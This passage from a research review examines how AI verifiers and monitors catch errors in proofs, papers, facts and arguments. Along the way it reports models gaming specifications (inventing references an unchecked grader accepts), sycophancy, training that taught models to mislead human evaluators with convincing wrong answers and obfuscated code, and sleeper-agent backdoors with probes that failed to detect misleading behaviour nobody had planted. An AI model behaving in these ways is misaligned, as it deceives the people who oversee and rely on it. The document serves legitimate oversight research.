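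DeepSeek's meta-verifier reads the proof and the analysis and judges whether the alleged errors exist, without the expert's notes that the meta-verifier in AdvancedMathBench uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on 49 critiques they had labelled as correct or flawed. The table shows how often each model's grade matched the label.

| Grader | Without a human critique | Compared with the main points of a human critique |
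|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

These were critiques of general responses rather than proofs, and nobody had trained the graders for the task, so DeepSeek's meta-verifier may be considerably better. It can also grade analyses of proofs that no expert has read. As a compromise, when only some examples have human critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues train another model on those examples, use it to predict the reward for the rest, and keep updating it as the verifier's critiques change. They report that this works about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

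Shao and colleagues went on to use their system to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

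In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues say that checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figures. The rule for giving a proof full marks is the weak point, because if the verifier misses a certain kind of error every time, it will label proofs with that error as sound and then train on those labels. AdvancedMathBench had nine flawed proofs that every pass accepted, which suggests that repeated analysis doesn't help with such errors.

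DeepSeek used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it together, the model tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76 per cent of the model's reward on the proof and 24 per cent on its assessment of the proof. A model that writes a worthless proof but accurately explains the proof's flaws receives a reward of 0.24, and it receives nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

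The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, after an extensive search in which it wrote, checked and revised many proofs. Human experts graded the final proofs, and they would probably have given much lower scores if the model had mainly learned to fool the verifier. The score is good evidence that the verifier was useful on competition problems, although it doesn't measure the verifier's catch rate.

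### Training on many examples without reasons

AutoMonitor-Bench allows a comparison with a much larger training set that had only yes-or-no labels. The benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, covers misbehaviour, which overlaps with error but is not the same thing. Its 1,505 pairs of bad and harmless responses fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations** (586 pairs) include harmful answers and insecure code.
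- **Sycophancy and bias** (481 pairs) covers responses that adopt a wrong answer hinted at in the question, for instance by a user who claims to be certain of it.
- **Specification gaming** (438 pairs) covers responses that exploit a loophole in the task. One request asks for a memo with three academic references and mentions that the checker won't verify them. The bad response makes them up.

The sycophantic responses most resemble misleading arguments, because the model may present reasoning for an answer that it took from the hint. The 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested tended to miss many of these responses, while raising few false alarms. Most of the 22 were chosen for their low cost, so the results are limited evidence about the strongest monitors.

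Yang and colleagues also asked the monitors to quote evidence for their accusations. The monitors then missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms, and the request made little difference on sycophancy. The researchers suggest that a hint's influence is often spread through a response, so there is no single passage to quote. Prompting a monitor for reasons is therefore a poor substitute for training it on whether its reasons are right.

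For the training experiment, they collected 153,581 examples from the first two categories, but none of specification gaming. They used these to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to classify each response as misbehaviour or not. The table shows the results on the benchmark, whose responses did not appear in the training data.

| Test material | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
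|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, code | 59% | 0% | 29% | 2% |
| Safety, questions | 17% | 12% | 51% | 17% |
| Sycophancy, questions | 54% | 17% | 5% | 16% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | 62% | 17% | 6% | 25% |
| Specification gaming, code | 49% | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Specification gaming, questions | 33% | 35% | 11% | 2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains were largely limited to misbehaviour similar to the training examples. On specification gaming in code, there were more misses but far fewer false alarms, as with the monitor trained only on insecure code.

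The average of the catch rate and the share of harmless responses passed is a rough measure that allows for this. On insecure code, the average rose from 56 to 99 per cent. On the other material covered in training, it rose by between 13 and 20 points. On specification gaming, which training did not cover, it rose by about 3.5 points for both code and questions, which is small enough to be chance. Training therefore did not help much with specification gaming, but it did not clearly make the monitor worse at it either.

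Training on one kind of example could distort the monitor's judgement much more. After training on the 40,140 sycophancy questions alone, its miss rate was at most 21 per cent on every kind of material, including specification gaming, but its false alarm rate was between 64 and 93 per cent. Even on new sycophancy questions, its accuracy, averaged over bad and harmless responses, fell from about 71 to 65 per cent. The training data, unlike the benchmark, did not have to pair each bad response with a harmless one. Too many bad examples could have taught the monitor to flag most responses, much as the hard proofs made the AdvancedMathBench verifier too strict.

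### Dataset size, label detail and coverage

About 3,200 examples with detailed labels produced a good verifier of proofs, while 153,581 examples with yes-or-no labels barely improved a monitor's performance on an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. These results don't establish that detailed labels matter more than the number of examples, because the proof verifier had an easier test. It had trained on the same kind of material, possibly including other proofs of the same theorems. The misbehaviour monitor also improved greatly on the kinds of material in its training data. The models also differed in training method and size, with one having 35 billion parameters and the other 4 billion.

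The results within AdvancedMathBench are a better guide to the value of detailed labels. Rewarding reasons instead of verdicts raised balanced F1 by 2.6 points, while adding the repaired proofs raised it by 12.7. The mix of sound and flawed examples seems to have mattered more than the reward for reasons. But the models could repair the proofs only because experts had explained what was wrong and how to fix it, so the detailed labels contributed to both improvements.

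A direct test would train the same model on the same examples, with and without reasons, and then test it on a kind of fault absent from the training data. The experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues comes closest. They trained models on one collection of human preferences and tested them on two other benchmarks, where the task was to choose the better response. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised the average score from 76.8 to 82.9 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 80.3 to 84.6 per cent for one with 30 billion. On creative writing, a subject outside the training data, rewarding only verdicts lowered the share of human reasons the model reproduced from 23.9 to 16.8 per cent, while rewarding both raised it to 25.3 per cent. Rewarding reasons therefore appears to help a model beyond its training data, but much less than within it. The experiment also tested general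 subjects such as code and mathematics, and did not deliberately leave a kind of fault out of the training data.

*ProofVerifier* (2026), unlike Kong and colleagues, keeps the verdict-only reward and relies on a large, varied set of proofs whose labels people have audited. Variety makes some shortcuts less reliable, since a cue that identifies flawed proofs by one model or in one subject may fail on others, but the verifier is still rewarded when it guesses the right verdict.

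Adding examples of a fault that a monitor already catches helps little. The 23,023 code examples alone were enough to eliminate misses on insecure code, so experts' time would have been better spent on specification gaming, even though Yang and colleagues found it the hardest category to collect examples of.

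## How well models catch outright errors

Kong and colleagues gave their monitor special training, but most published results come from general models prompted to look for errors. In mathematics alone, the catch rates of leading models range from 38 to 96 per cent. Some of this spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from who wrote the flawed text and how the researchers selected it.

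### A harder test

*ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The labels show that a correct final answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a faulty step rose from 3.5 per cent on the easiest set of problems to 51.8 per cent on the hardest.

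Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best open verifiers of its time, is a process reward model, which scores each step and treats a score below some threshold as a sign of an error. Its balanced F1 was 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify.

The two tests differ in several ways. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify, whereas weaker models wrote those in ProcessBench. Hard2Verify's annotators also rejected steps that were true but lacked enough justification. In Hard2Verify, 78.5 per cent of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as a request for a proof, compared with about 10 per cent in ProcessBench. A verifier can therefore rarely rely on knowing the final answer. Pandit and colleagues add that process reward models estimate whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is sound.

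They tested 29 verifiers in October 2025. The table gives the balanced F1 of six of them on three tasks.

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
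| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but it and the other weak verifiers failed on Hard2Verify because they marked nearly every step as correct. More reasoning helped the stronger verifiers. gpt-oss-120b's score for judging each step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

Catch rates also depended on which model wrote the solution. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three writers, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for every verifier to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. A catch rate measured on one generation of models will therefore probably be too high for the next.

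Experts don't agree perfectly on such proofs either, but they agree with one another more than models agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into official solutions to six competition problems, and two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time and were within one mark of each other 85 per cent of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed that closely with the experts' marks.

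### Strict and lenient verifiers

VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests verification, appeared in July 2026. The table shows how nine of the eleven models judged its 888 model-written proofs. In the middle column, a model gets only half credit for rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Score when reasons count | Valid proofs accepted |
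|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.1% | 50.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 43.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% |

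GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A model judged some proofs against a longer human proof and objected that they omitted the case of a cube, which the human proof covered but the statement to be proved did not require. Experts overturned three of the model's 29 objections for this reason and upheld the other 26.

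Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite fault, accepting 62 per cent of the invalid proofs. But its rejections were more reliable. If half the proofs were invalid, 91 per cent of its rejections would be right, compared with 78 per cent of GPT-5.5's. It also gave better reasons, earning an average of 0.92 marks per invalid proof rejected, against 0.75 for GPT-5.5. A mathematician who read only Opus's objections would waste little time, but could not treat its approval as a sign that a proof was valid.

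GPT-5.4, an older model, did much better on other material. In *FaithSieve* (2026), it read each proof once and missed only eight of 197 flawed olympiad proofs and four of 70 flawed university proofs. It wrongly flagged 33 of 153 sound olympiad proofs and 22 of 130 sound university proofs, so it was also somewhat strict. The most likely reason for the gap is that Kong and colleagues had removed the easy cases.

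*FaithSieve* also proposes giving the verifier formal evidence, which reduced the false alarms to 14 and nine. Finding the error remained difficult. GPT-5.4 rejected 189 flawed olympiad proofs with this method, but named the wrong step as the first error in 43 of them.

The harm done by a lenient verifier depends on what happens after a proof passes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model search for olympiad proofs, and the search on each problem stops once the verifiers accept one. Accepting an invalid proof therefore prevents the system from finding a valid one. When the researchers relaxed the rule to require only 14 favourable judgements out of 16, the share of incorrect proofs accepted rose from about 1 to 17 per cent, and the system accepted one more incorrect proof for each additional correct one. The 300 proofs in this test included many that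 were difficult to judge, so the rates would be lower in the full pool.

Two benchmarks of research-level computer science report good results with automated verifiers, but on small samples. The verifier in *TCS-BENCH* (2026) agreed with experts on over 90 per cent of 100 proofs, but this figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a proof passes if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs accept it. One of the researchers inspected ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no wrong proofs about 6 per cent of the time.

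### Errors that pass unnoticed

Kong and colleagues sorted the invalid proofs that two verifiers accepted by the kind of error each contained.

| Kind of error | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, such as a logical leap, a circular argument or a miscalculation | 74 | 152 |
| Structure, such as an incomplete argument | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy, such as proving the wrong thing | 11 | 34 |
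| Assumptions, such as a misapplied theorem | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

They conclude that verifiers have trouble with faults that are visible only in the argument as a whole. The counts alone can't establish this, because they don't include how many errors of each kind the verifiers caught. If most invalid proofs contain reasoning errors, most of the missed errors will be reasoning errors too. The mix of errors is similar in both columns even though Intern missed more than twice as many proofs, which fits this simpler explanation.

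Pandit and colleagues examined steps that the open model Seed-OSS-36B had wrongly accepted, and found that it often accepted claims that were only partly supported. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, as *x* and *x*² are at *x* = 1. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Its reasoning about the other cases could have been right, so a verifier would have had to work out the full list of cases to notice the omission.

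False premises can be hard to notice because they look like background knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) studied eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. All eight relied on an unproved claim. One proof presented a false statement about two probability measures as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the reasoning that followed was correct. The proof cited no source for the statement, so checking citations would not have exposed the error.

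The detector searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a model whether the claim needs support. It found a problem in four of the eight proofs. Most of the other four applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, without using any such phrase. To catch this kind of error, a verifier has to recall the theorem's conditions and check whether the problem meets them.

Misapplied theorems were rare among the errors that GPT-5.5 missed in VerifierBench. Textbook theorems have well-documented conditions, which may make their misuse easier to spot than the misuse of theorems in new research. Kong and colleagues may also have classed some unsupported claims as logical leaps.

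### Whether better provers are better verifiers

Kong and colleagues compared models' skill at proving and at verifying proofs on 31 doctoral-level problems. Eleven models wrote their own proofs and judged 91 existing proofs. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Proving skill correlated at 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.492 with accepting valid ones, and 0.214 with balanced F1. All three verification scores took the quality of the models' reasons into account.

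GPT-5.5 was the best prover but accepted only 53 per cent of the valid proofs of these problems. GLM-5.2, a middling prover, had the highest balanced F1. Without the two weakest provers, which were also the two weakest verifiers, the correlation between proving ability and balanced F1 would be about −0.44. With so few models, the correlation is not distinguishable from zero with or without those two.

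Balanced F1 also depends on both how well a model tells valid proofs from invalid ones and how strict it is. A better prover may notice more gaps and then object to too many of them. The correlation of 0.214 is therefore weak evidence that proving skill doesn't matter, and the correlation of 0.784 is fairly good evidence that it helps models find errors.

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested how much worse smaller models are than larger ones at checking competition proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of sound proofs accepted, ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent, giving the same verdict on three runs for up to 25 per cent fewer proofs.

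In both studies, weaker models fell short mainly by missing errors. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, the smaller models' miss rates were on average 13.3 percentage points higher than those of the leading models, while their false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The leading models also generally scored higher overall in those tests, but Kong and colleagues found that proving skill did not reliably predict overall performance, measured by balanced F1.

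Naik and colleagues nevertheless argue that small models already have most of the ability they need. Their set of 12 checks with varied prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, about the same as the leading models. But they tested only competition problems, and their results may not carry over to doctoral-level proofs like those in VerifierBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was about 72 per cent.

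In a more hopeful comparison, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own solutions. The models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check. However, this result is easy to achieve, because a model that approves all its own steps will judge exactly as many correctly as it wrote correctly. To exceed that share, it only needs to flag slightly more wrong steps than correct ones.

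### Models released since July 2026

No published study appears to have tested a model released since July 2026 on a large set of expert-graded proofs. The closest is *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Terra and a version of Claude Opus judged the same 57 proofs. Both models accepted 32 and rejected 14. They disagreed about the other 11, so at least one model was wrong on each of those. The study had no expert labels for these verdicts, and both models may also have been wrong on some of the proofs where they agreed.

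In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly classified all 102 short programs as genuine solutions or hidden attempts to cheat, taking under 14 seconds on each. But Astra had also written the programs, and the researchers describe the problems as synthetic and the functions as fairly simple. In code review, Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs in CRBugBench, which suggests that proof results from the first half of 2026 may already understate what the newest models can do.

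### Errors in scientific papers

A scientific paper can contain errors in its data, images or methods as well as in its reasoning. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers. Because authors may dispute an alleged mistake, SPOT includes only errors that the original authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and 6.1 per cent of its objections matched a listed error. Together, these rates imply that it raised about four objections per paper.

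The 6.1 per cent precision may be too low, because SPOT counts any objection that is not on its list of errors as false. The 21.1 per cent recall covers all kinds of error, but results varied widely between them. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated figures.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 of SPOT's errors in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2 per cent) in a single reading. Google's tool, PAT, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7 per cent). PAT divides a paper into overlapping segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports. In one case, PAT constructed a counterexample to a false claim that Gemini alone had accepted and on which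 the paper's main theorem depended.

Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's original 21.1 per cent, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The original figure covers duplicated images and other errors that they left out, and it comes from a stricter grader, as they acknowledge. The improvement from 16 to 26 is a fairer comparison, but they report no false alarm rate for it.

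In a trial of PAT, authors at two computer science conferences received reports on more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 answered a survey. The feedback was mostly or entirely factual according to 55.8 per cent of respondents at the more theoretical conference and 64.8 per cent at the other, but more than 90 per cent at each found it mostly or very helpful. About one in ten at the more theoretical conference and one in three at the other reported a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

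False alarms could make a model useless for screening papers in general. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90 per cent of the articles in six journals. Some of those articles surely had mistakes, but warnings on nearly every paper wouldn't help an editor find them.

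Tests with inserted errors give a similarly wide range of catch rates:

- Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, had models insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5 located 39.1 per cent of them when allowed ten guesses.
- *ProReviewer* (2026) counted how often AI-written reviews mentioned an error inserted into each of 115 papers. Three systems that used a model with 397 billion parameters mentioned 15 to 21 per cent. ProReviewer, a trained system with only 8 billion parameters, mentioned 27 per cent.
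- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52.

Some of these differences come from the instructions the models were given. A general review has to cover a paper's importance and clarity as well as its errors, and ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 errors. One of them, Pixtral-Large, caught 14 to 18 per cent with ordinary instructions and 25 per cent when told to verify the paper. With ordinary instructions, neither model caught any case in which a paper reported a trend in the wrong direction.

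The number of comments also matters, because someone has to read them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked the 400 or more that did not match a planted error. Opus 4.8 made 227. Together, all the systems tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, but an editor using them all might have to read hundreds of comments per paper, many of them duplicates. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

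The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about this.

### Errors in factual writing

A monitor can check a factual claim more easily when it has the source, because it then only has to judge whether the source supports the claim. Models still often make claims that the source doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara in October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent when summarising a document they were given.

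At those rates, false alarms are a serious problem for a checker. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones. If 19.2 per cent of summaries are bad, about two thirds of its flags will be right, but if 6.5 per cent are bad, only about a third will be.

Checkers also do worse when the evidence is harder to find. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Scores fell when the relevant passage was in a longer source or when there were several sources. All four open models also did worse when they saw the question and the full answer along with the claim. A score from a benchmark that pairs each claim with one short passage will therefore overstate how well a checker does when it has to search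 for its evidence.

A checker can also decline to give a verdict. In *LiveFact* (2026), which tests models on news stories, GPT-5.2 often withheld judgement on claims that the evidence clearly contradicted. The paper attributes this to caution about sensitive political news rather than an inability to see the contradiction. A test that allows only "real" and "fake" cannot record such an answer, although telling a reader that a false claim is uncertain is better than telling them it is true.

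## Detecting misleading arguments

Checking each claim against a source does little to show that an argument is misleading when all its claims are true. The answer about traffic cameras misled by leaving out a comparison. Arguments can also mislead in other ways, and detecting each requires different information.

### Forms of misleading argument

Suppose a school asks a model whether a reading app helps pupils. The table gives five invented replies.

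| Form | Example | What a monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion, faulty reasons | The app does help, but the reply's reason is that pupils who kept using it read better than those who gave up. | A check of the reasoning that ignores whether the conclusion is right |
| Selected evidence | "Two trials found that the app helped." Six others found no effect. | The other trials |
| Omitted condition | "Pupils made a year's progress in one term." Only pupils with a personal tutor did. | The trial's full report |
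| Shift in a word's meaning | "Pupils read 50 pages a day on the app, and pupils who read more do better in exams." The app counts a page as read when a pupil opens it. | The meaning of the word each time it appears |
| Unearned confidence | "The app will certainly help your pupils." The only evidence is one trial with 30 pupils. | An estimate of how strong the evidence is |

A careful monitor could detect from the text alone that the reasoning is faulty, because people who already read well are more likely to keep using a reading app. It might also flag the possible shift in meaning, but it couldn't confirm the shift without information about how the app counts pages.

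Selective evidence and omitted conditions are harder to catch because the text contains no trace of what was left out. Every summary leaves things out, so a monitor should flag an omission only if the missing fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Six trials that found no effect would change it, but the names of the schools that took part probably wouldn't. A monitor can apply this test only if it has the missing fact or has enough reason to search for it. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions.

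An argument can express unearned confidence even if its evidence is real and its conclusion is true. The trial with 30 pupils might justify "could help" but not "will certainly help". Experts can disagree about how much confidence the evidence justifies, so labels for this fault are likely to be less reliable than labels for arithmetic errors.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Python650, the programming dataset in FindTheFlaws, is the clearest test of detecting faulty reasons for a correct conclusion. It has 648 problems, each with a program that either works or contains a bug. GPT-4 wrote two arguments about each program, one claiming that it works and one that it doesn't, so exactly one reaches the correct conclusion.

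Recchia and colleagues then had two programmers examine each problem. The programmers first decided for themselves whether the program worked and had to supply test cases to support their answer. They then read both arguments and commented on any false, illogical or misleading passages. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict.

Many of the arguments were faulty partly because of how the researchers produced them. They had chosen the buggy programs because GPT-4 failed to notice the bug. To get an argument against such a program, they gave GPT-4 a prompt that implied there was a bug and asked it to point the bug out. The prompt therefore gave GPT-4 the right verdict, but GPT-4 often could not identify the reason and could easily make one up.

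One program in the dataset is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It skips any height equal to the one before, so if the two tallest mountains are equally high, it prints only two numbers. An argument that the program is wrong because it sorts the heights from lowest to highest would have the right conclusion but a false reason, since the program sorts them from highest to lowest. A programmer who trusted the argument would reverse the order, which would leave the old bug and add a new one.

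The table shows how often monitors named the flaw that a programmer had described. The first row comes from the 2026 version of the study and gives the best score by any model on each set. The named models' scores come from the 2025 version.

| | Arguments with the wrong verdict | Faulty arguments with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, 2026 | 76.8% | 40.1% |
| Expert baseline | 59.6% | 26.4% |
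| o3-mini | 59.9% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.9% | 6.7% |

Every model did much worse when the argument's verdict was right. A wrong verdict helps the monitor, which can work out whether the program runs correctly and then look for the error in the argument. The best model judged whether verdicts were right with an F1 of 0.970. When the verdict is right, the monitor lacks this clue and has to examine the reasons themselves. Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures by hand and concluded that both models and people often missed subtle errors in these arguments.

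The expert baseline can't show whether the models outperformed people. In most of these cases, only one of the two programmers had found a flaw. The researchers used that programmer's comment as the correct answer and the other's as the baseline, so the baseline could not match it in those cases. The baseline's 26.4 per cent mainly reflects how often both programmers objected to the same thing. By contrast, they agreed on whether the program itself worked 96.6 per cent of the time.

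The programmers' disagreement also makes the 40.1 per cent hard to interpret, because one programmer may have missed a real flaw or the other may have objected to something harmless. If a quarter of the recorded flaws were not flaws, a perfect monitor would score only 75 per cent. A university lecturer in computer science settled 32 disputes about whether programs worked. A similar review of the arguments would show how much of the drop comes from incorrect labels.

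The task's definition may also have lowered the models' scores. The researchers describe the task as checking whether an argument accurately describes the program's correctness. An argument that rejects a buggy program for an imaginary reason is still right that the program is incorrect, so a model could reasonably accept it without mentioning the reason. The dataset also contains only faulty arguments, so it can't measure how often a monitor objects to sound ones.

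### Datasets of half-truths

Most datasets of false statements are of little use for testing this kind of monitor. Recchia and colleagues note that most hallucination datasets in a recent survey check only whether a text is faithful to its source or instructions. A text that tells half the truth can pass that check in every sentence. They consider FELM (2023) the dataset most comparable to their own sentence-level data, because it also marks and explains factual errors. But two thirds of its prompts are school mathematics problems, requests for recommendations or pieces of writing, and questions from general collections.

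MontageLie, the benchmark of reordered stories, is closer to what is needed, since all the events in its misleading texts happen in the original stories. But it covers only one way of misleading, and a model wrote its retellings on request. The sentence-level arguments in FindTheFlaws contain a wider range of misleading statements. Researchers could use the experts' comments to separate these from the false statements and measure how often a monitor catches each kind. This would probably take less work than building a new dataset, because the experts have already done the slow work of commenting on the arguments.

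Half-truths also make it harder to say where an argument goes wrong. Suppose step 2 of a solution is true but encourages the reader to make a false assumption, and step 5 states that assumption outright. Recchia and colleagues point out that reasonable people may disagree about which step is the first error. If a dataset records only one of them, a monitor that chooses the other will be scored as wrong. Recording both steps, and noting which is false and which is misleading, would avoid this problem.

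### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The misleading arguments in these datasets mostly exist because researchers asked for them. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training with human feedback could produce such arguments without anyone intending it. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice.
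- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a competition problem.

Both tasks had reliable answers, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what was true. They trained small models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched human judgements almost as well as people's judgements matched each other.

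They then recruited 35 people to judge answers to reading questions and ten students to judge programs. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question or ten for each program, and earned more money for correct judgements.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate. To make the comparison fair, they calculated it only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

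| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

People also approved more answers, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, although the models barely became more accurate. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

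When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the models learned to write convincing errors because of the flawed rewards, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

Only some of these convincing errors were misleading arguments in the sense used here. The trained reading model invented statistics, which a monitor could catch by checking the passage. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these are harder to catch because the quotations are accurate. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

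The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. People who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on writing tests, and the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of a person's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the person's first test.

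The study is good evidence that training can have this effect, but it used small models from 2023 and gave people little time. It doesn't show how often current models mislead people, or whether people would still have been misled with a critic's help.

### From planted deception to the unplanned kind

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activations instead of its text. Researchers at Anthropic had already built a probe for "sleeper agents", which are models trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. They trained the probe on just two examples, in which a model answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. It distinguished the sleeper agent's bad programs from its good ones almost perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 99.3 per cent.

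Wen and colleagues strengthened the probe with a small neural network and tuned its settings. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model they had trained themselves. They conclude that deception planted by researchers can differ in kind from deception that emerges on its own, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other.

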